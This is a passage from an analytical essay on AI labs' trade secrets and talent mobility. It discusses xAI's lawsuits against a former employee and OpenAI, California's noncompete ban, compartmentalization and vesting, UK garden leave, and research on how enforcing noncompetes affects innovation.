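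xAI's early success against Li also made its case against OpenAI harder to win. Because he never started work there, the judge had no basis for inferring that he used xAI's secrets on OpenAI's behalf. Beck Reed Riden presents this as a strategic tension that other plaintiffs should consider. Still, a lab that mainly wants to keep its code from a rival should probably make the same choice, since the order kept Li away from OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its files. A lab that waited for a rival to use its code would have a better claim for damages, but it would no longer have the secret to itself.

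A few days before xAI filed its appeal, Apple sued OpenAI over confidential hardware designs and manufacturing processes (The News International's *Why OpenAI wants $1 million from Elon Musk’s xAI amid Apple lawsuit*, 2026). Apple alleges that OpenAI worked with former Apple employees to take this information and speed up its own consumer hardware business. OpenAI has hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to defend it (Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*). Apple still has to prove its claims, but it has accused OpenAI itself of taking part, which xAI failed to do convincingly. Copying may also be easier to detect in hardware, because an expert can take a device apart and look for a copied design, while a model's answers reveal little about how it was made.

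### What a failed lawsuit can still do

OpenAI, the defendant, argues that xAI sued to discourage its own employees from joining a rival and had no real secrets to protect in the case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026)). Companies do sometimes sue for that reason. In a California case that ended in 2009, the chief executive of FLIR Systems testified that his company could not tolerate "a direct competitive threat" from two former officers. The court ordered FLIR to pay about $1.6 million in legal fees, under a state law similar to the federal one.

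For a frontier lab, such a penalty is small. If a training method is worth $100 million, as Dario Amodei said some are, a lawsuit that cost $2 million in total would be worth the expense if it raised the chance of keeping the method secret by two percentage points. The threat of paying the other side's fees is therefore unlikely to deter xAI, though it may deter a small company from suing on a hunch.

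An employee stands to lose much more than a company, relative to what they have. Li lost his new job, and federal agents took his phones and computers. In its complaint against OpenAI, xAI also named people it accused only of changing employers. Any researcher who read about these cases would have good reason not to take files from their old lab.

But the suits did not stop researchers from moving between labs. Several of the best-known moves happened in 2026, after both suits had begun. It is harder to tell whether new hires became more careful about what they said, because there is no record of what they chose not to say. Most likely, fewer people copy files, but they talk about as freely as before. OpenAI says it already requires recruits to agree not to bring or use a former employer's confidential information. That agreement makes the company easier to defend, but recruits may not know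 what remembered information it covers.

Suing can also reveal useful information about the company that sues. To show that it had trade secrets, xAI said publicly that they covered its methods for tokenization (how a model breaks up text), its allocation of chips among tasks, and the cabling, power and cooling of its data centers. These descriptions are too general for a rival to build anything from, but they show where xAI thinks its advantages lie. The complaint against Li also revealed that xAI took 17 days to notice Li's alleged copying of its files, which could help anyone else planning to copy them.

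An insight is riskier to describe in a lawsuit than source code, because an exact description may be all a rival needs. California requires a plaintiff to identify its secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence. Courts can keep the description from the public, but the defendant's side has to see enough to respond. OpenAI says its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI before the suit exactly what information was missing, so that they could check whether OpenAI had it, and that xAI did not reply. OpenAI treats this as a sign that xAI had no real case, but xAI may also have been reluctant to tell its closest competitor which of its files mattered most.

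## Does California's ban on noncompetes make insights impossible to keep?

The rulings in xAI's suit left OpenAI free to ask recruits about their past work. In most states, a lab can lower the risk of departing researchers sharing its insights with a rival by having them sign noncompetes. In California a noncompete is void, and since 2024 it has been illegal for an employer even to require one. A lab there may still be able to keep an important insight for a long time.

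### What section 16600 voids

The ban dates from 1872 and has been section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code since 1941, according to Burnham Brown's *Analysis of Edwards v. Arthur Andersen, LLP* (2008). The section, published in the California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024), voids any contract to the extent that the contract keeps someone from doing lawful work of any kind. The main exception covers people who sell a business, so a lab that buys a startup outright can probably bind the founders for a while, but not engineers who own none of the company.

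Federal judges in California used to allow narrower restraints. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008) explains that the state's Supreme Court rejected them in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). So a lab can't make a noncompete enforceable by limiting it to, say, three named rivals and six months.

Two laws strengthened the ban from January 2024. SB 699, the California Legislature's *Contracts in restraint of trade* (2023), makes noncompetes unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them. It also lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce one, and recover their legal fees if they win. The legislature found that California employers were still having workers sign clearly void clauses, so it passed AB 1076, which makes it unlawful to put one in an employment contract. Employers had until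 February 14, 2024 to send written notice that any such clause was void to current employees and anyone who had worked for them after January 1, 2022.

Neither law affects confidentiality clauses that protect trade secrets, or restraints that apply only during employment, according to the law firm WSGR. A lab can offer to keep a departing researcher on the payroll for some months, and she may not work for a rival while she remains on it. But she can probably decline and join a rival immediately. A lab also can't keep her from working for a rival by calling everything she learned confidential. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court voided confidentiality terms so broad that they worked as a noncompete. O'Melveny's *California Requires Notifying Employees of Void Noncompete Agreements by February 14, 2024* (2024) also describes this limit.

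### The argument that secrets cannot last

The case for impossibility needs four premises:

1. Key insights fit in one person's memory.
2. People who know them will join rivals while the insights still matter.
3. The law cannot stop those people from moving or, in practice, from using what they remember.
4. Nothing else a lab can do is enough.

A researcher can carry a single compact insight to a new lab in her memory, but a lab's lead usually consists of many. Suppose that 20 equally valuable insights together triple a lab's training efficiency, the performance it gets from a given amount of compute. Each then adds about 6%. A researcher who leaves with three of them brings her new lab an 18% improvement, and her old lab keeps exclusive use of the other 17. If one insight accounts for most of the gain, as may have happened with reasoning, she could take most of the lead with her.

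The chance that someone who knows an insight joins a rival in time depends on how many people know it and how long it stays valuable. The departure calculation in the account of Meta's recruiting assumed that 5% of those people join a rival each year. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 team provides a rough check. The 2021 paper names 29 authors, and Nolan reports that 13 have since left, or about 11% a year. If 60% of them joined direct competitors, the same share as among DeepMind's recent leavers, the rate would be nearly 7%. At the assumed 5%, a secret that five people know and that matters for three months has only a 6% chance of reaching a rival this way. If 100 people know it and it matters for a year, it will almost certainly reach one.

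The legal premise is mostly true in California, where courts have rejected inevitable disclosure. The xAI rulings also show how hard it is to hold a new employer responsible for what a recruit may have remembered. Still, a recruit who reveals a remembered secret can be liable even if the new employer is not. Some recruits will keep quiet to avoid liability or because they promised to. The premise is weaker outside California, because many courts will enforce a reasonable noncompete.

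### What else a lab can do

Compartmentalization reduces the number of people who could leave with an insight. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a policy called "information tenting". While the company was developing o1, staff on the project had to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing it in a shared office. The policy may have helped OpenAI keep its lead in reasoning for most of a year, although news of the project had leaked by November 2023. Shlegeris's estimate of how much technical employees know suggests that labs already withhold a lot from their own staff.

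But the people who train a model need to know how to train it. Researchers who can't see one another's results will repeat failed experiments and miss useful combinations of ideas. The labs are also growing fast. Nolan puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at roughly 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. At Anthropic's rate, if all technical staff had access to a secret, two and a half times as many people would know it a year later. To keep that number constant, the lab would have to cut the share of staff with access by 60% every year.

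Secrecy can also make people want to leave. DeepMind's embargo on sensitive papers annoyed researchers who had joined to do open science. The founder of Zeki Data told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with the tighter rules. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. Departing staff also blamed low morale, better pay elsewhere and frustration with Google's position, so the embargo is at most part of the cause.

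Labs also pay people to stay. Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares that vest, meaning she comes to own them in stages and loses the rest if she quits. California allows this, but a lab can't penalize her for joining a competitor by taking back what she has already earned. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the state's Supreme Court struck down a pension term that did so.

A worse weakness of vesting is that the lab has to keep everyone who knows a secret, while a rival has to hire only one of them. Say ten people know an insight worth $100 million to a rival, and each would lose $5 million in unvested shares by leaving. The lab has committed $50 million in shares to keeping them, but the rival can get the insight by replacing one person's $5 million. To make that hire unprofitable, the lab would need each of the ten to have about $100 million in unvested shares. Rivals usually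 want the person's skill as well as the insight, which makes them willing to pay even more.

Competition for staff also pushes labs to let shares vest sooner. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares. Once researchers have the money, it no longer gives them a reason to stay. Xuechen Li resigned from xAI three days after he received the last payment for his shares.

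### Staying ahead without keeping secrets

A lab can also accept that its insights will spread and rely on having newer ones. Its edge then depends on how fast it improves and how far behind its rivals are. If training efficiency multiplies by *g* each year and rivals are always *d* months behind, they need *g* raised to the power *d*/12 times as much compute as the leader to reach the same performance.

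| Transfer delay | Edge if efficiency triples each year | Edge if efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3 | 10 |

Tripling is close to the historical pace of about 2.8 times a year. At that pace, a model that costs the leader $1 billion in compute would cost a rival three months behind about $1.3 billion, which a rich company can afford. A rival a year behind would pay $3 billion. A fixed delay is worth more when progress is faster, so a lab that expects AI to speed up its research has more reason to spend money on secrecy.

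These figures are upper limits, because they assume that all progress starts at the leading lab. If half of the improvement, in multiplicative terms, came from published work or from discoveries that every lab makes at about the same time, a 12-month delay at the slower pace would give an edge of 1.7 instead of 3. The delay may also shrink, because faster research would help rivals copy or rediscover insights. If rivals caught up faster in proportion to the speedup in research, a three-month delay would shrink to about six weeks, and the edge would still be 1.3.

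This weakens the fourth premise more than compartmentalization or pay does. A lab can stay ahead for years even if it loses every insight within months. However, staying ahead this way is different from keeping an insight, and it requires the lab to go on finding new ones faster than its rivals.

### A year's wait in London

Google DeepMind is based in London, where employers can enforce reasonable noncompetes. Former employees cited by TechSpot say noncompetes often last six months for people working on projects like Gemini and a year for senior researchers, with some of that time on garden leave. Google told Business Insider that it uses noncompetes "selectively", according to TechRepublic. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week asking how to escape.

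A year of garden leave is long compared with the two and a half months that Shlegeris thinks inside information is typically worth. The leave also doesn't get shorter as research speeds up. If efficiency triples each year, a researcher who waits 12 months arrives with methods a third as efficient as her old lab's current ones. Her new employer may already have methods as good as hers.

She still arrives with her judgment and skill, and a wait doesn't stop insights from spreading in ways that don't require anyone to change jobs. Google also employs AI researchers in California who can leave for a rival at once. If an insight is known in both London and California, its secrecy depends mostly on the California staff. TechRepublic reports that some London researchers were considering a move to California. SB 699 would let them argue that their noncompetes were unenforceable there, though an English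 court might not agree.

Britain may soon give up some of this protection. In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter in which 20 founders opposed noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave (Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA). On October 9 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law against noncompetes that stop startups from hiring (James (2026), in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). Finance and consulting groups asked him to reform the clauses rather than scrap them, according to Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*. According to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*, the government's next Budget did little to clarify the plan.

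The details matter a lot for DeepMind. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to rely more on garden leave if they lose noncompetes. A long notice period away from the office protects an insight that goes stale within a year about as well as a noncompete does. The government has said it will also look at long notice periods.

### Evidence from other industries

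The idea that California benefits from its ban comes largely from the law professor Ronald Gilson. In 1999 he proposed that the ban helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology corridor around Boston, because Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not. Engineers in California could take what they knew to another firm or start their own, so ideas spread faster.

Skeptics reply that the two places differed less than this explanation requires. Engineers on Route 128 also changed jobs and founded companies, and California firms could hold on to people with lawsuits, long contracts and deferred pay. The personal computer also displaced the minicomputers that Boston firms specialized in, which would have hurt those firms under any employment law. The Boston area later recovered and remains a major center, especially in the life sciences. Comparing two regions can't settle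 which of these causes mattered most.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, instead studied what happened when states changed their rules. They scored how easily employers could enforce noncompetes in each state from 1991 to 2014 and found 73 changes, about 90% of which came from court decisions. In Virginia in 2002, for example, a judge held that an employer who had an employee sign a noncompete after she started had to give her more than continued employment in return. Such rulings come from disputes between particular employers and employees, so they are unlikely to be responses to the state's economy. The main analysis compares 15 states, from four years before their first change to ten years after it, with 11 states that had no changes.

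An average-sized move toward stricter enforcement of noncompetes reduced patenting by 16–18%, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. At publicly traded firms, it raised spending on research and development relative to assets by 10.4%, which supports the employers' argument that they invest more when staff can't take the results to a competitor. But the same firms' patents fell by 27%. Patents that drew on other American companies' work fell twice as much as other patents, which suggests that the firms lost more by learning less from other companies than they gained from the extra spending.

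In *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) found much the same from 26 changes between 1991 and 2016. Patenting fell by 13%, and they expected moves by inventors to fall by 22%. Their later summary put the five-year falls at 14% and 31%. Patenting fell by 32% in young technical fields, against about 13% in older ones. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement reduced the number of new businesses, but Reinmuth and Rockall found little effect.

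These are good studies of noncompetes, but patents are a poor stand-in for AI insights because a patent publishes the invention, and labs have chosen not to publish the insights at issue here. Reinmuth and Rockall note that patents miss research methods, unfinished work and knowledge of what doesn't work, which are much of what an AI researcher takes to a new lab. Both teams checked whether firms had replaced patents with secrecy and found little sign of it. However, Johnson and colleagues' test used whether a company mentioned valuable trade secrets in its annual report. In their sample, 87% of companies already did, and the test could not detect whether those companies were keeping more secrets than before.

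Johnson and colleagues also left California out of their main estimate, because its patenting grew too fast in the 1990s for any other state to serve as a comparison. Adding it back, along with two other omitted states, did not reduce the estimated harm. Noncompetes do reduce movement between employers, and with it the flow of knowledge, which is a more useful finding for AI labs. If California enforced them, its labs would probably keep insights longer and the field would probably find fewer, though the size of either effect in AI is unknown.

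### Whether labs should be able to keep them

Supporters of California's rule count the spread of knowledge as a benefit. A method that spreads to five labs improves the models at all five, and people can leave to start a sixth. Turnover also makes it harder for one company to dominate. If efficiency rose tenfold a year and rivals stayed a year behind, they would need ten times the leader's compute to match its models, and they might never catch up. Such a long delay is less likely when staff can leave at any time.

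*Noncompete Agreements, Innovation, and National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the opposite case. It argues that trade secret suits take years, cost millions and begin only after the secret is out, whereas a noncompete can prevent the disclosure. The argument applies well to AI insights, because a court can order the return of a file but can't make a competitor forget an idea. The paper also points to Chinese companies' recruitment of semiconductor engineers and warns that the United States faces the same risk.

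The security argument is a weaker case for noncompetes between American labs. A noncompete would mostly stop moves from one California company to another, and it would be hard to enforce against someone already working in China. Limits on access to secrets protect against both spies and departing employees, without stopping anyone from changing jobs. States still decide whether to allow noncompetes. The Federal Trade Commission approved a national ban in April 2024, but a court in Texas set it aside that August, and Jenner & Block's *Employers Beware* calls the rule "now-defunct".

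If AI systems do more of the research, fewer people may need to know each insight. A lab whose systems ran the experiments and put the results straight into the training code might need five people to understand a method that 20 know today. At the assumed rate of departures, that would cut the yearly chance of losing at least one of them to a rival from 64% to 23%. The insight would be stored mainly in files, which are easier to monitor than memories and easier to describe to a court.

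The number could also rise. A researcher who supervises many AI systems may see the results of more projects than one who runs her own experiments, and an internal assistant that can search all of a lab's logs would undo much of the lab's compartmentalization unless the lab restricted what each person could ask. Rivals' AI systems would be searching for the same insights. A lab with much more computing power than its competitors might still keep its lead by searching more, but labs with similar resources could find one another's secrets quickly even if nobody changed jobs.
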